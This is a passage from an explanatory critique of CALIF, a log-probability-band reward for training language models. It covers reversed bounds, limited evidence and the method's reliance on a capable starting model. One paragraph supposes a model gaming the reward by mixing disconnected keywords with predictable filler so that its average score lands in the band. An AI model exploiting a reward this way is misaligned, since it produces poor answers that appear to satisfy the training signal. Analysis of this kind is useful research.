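Another problem arises when ℓ₀ is higher than ℓ₁, which leaves no band. CALIF then gives no bonus, keeps the verifier reward for answers up to ℓ₁, and gives nothing to answers above it. If the bounds in the worked example were swapped, the one-word answer at −5 would earn 1 and the full answer at −1.5 would earn 0.

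Yoon and colleagues do not report how often the bounds are reversed. If a constraint hardly changes how the model writes, the two sampled answers are almost interchangeable, and the bounds would be reversed about half the time. The wider band in their test should have fewer reversals, and the model did satisfy slightly more constraints with it. But the difference was about six prompts out of 300, which is too small to show that fewer reversals caused it.

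A model might also learn to exploit the average. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens of disconnected keywords with an average log-probability of −5 and 80 tokens of predictable filler with an average of −0.5. Its overall score is −1.4, which falls inside the band from the example. The reported results show no sign of this. CALIF's share of distinct token pairs was 0.698, close to the starting model's 0.713, and quality held up. A more capable model, or one trained for longer, might still learn the exploit.

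The method also depends on the starting model answering requests well, because its answers define the band. It is therefore unsuitable for most base models, which do not yet answer requests reliably. Even Qwen3-1.7B had an average quality of 3.98 out of 10 on constrained prompts before training, and CALIF kept it at that level. A developer who wants better answers than the starting model gives needs a score that is higher for those answers.

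All the evidence for CALIF comes from one 2026 paper by the team that designed it. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, and the tests of the individual bounds used only the 1.7-billion-parameter model.
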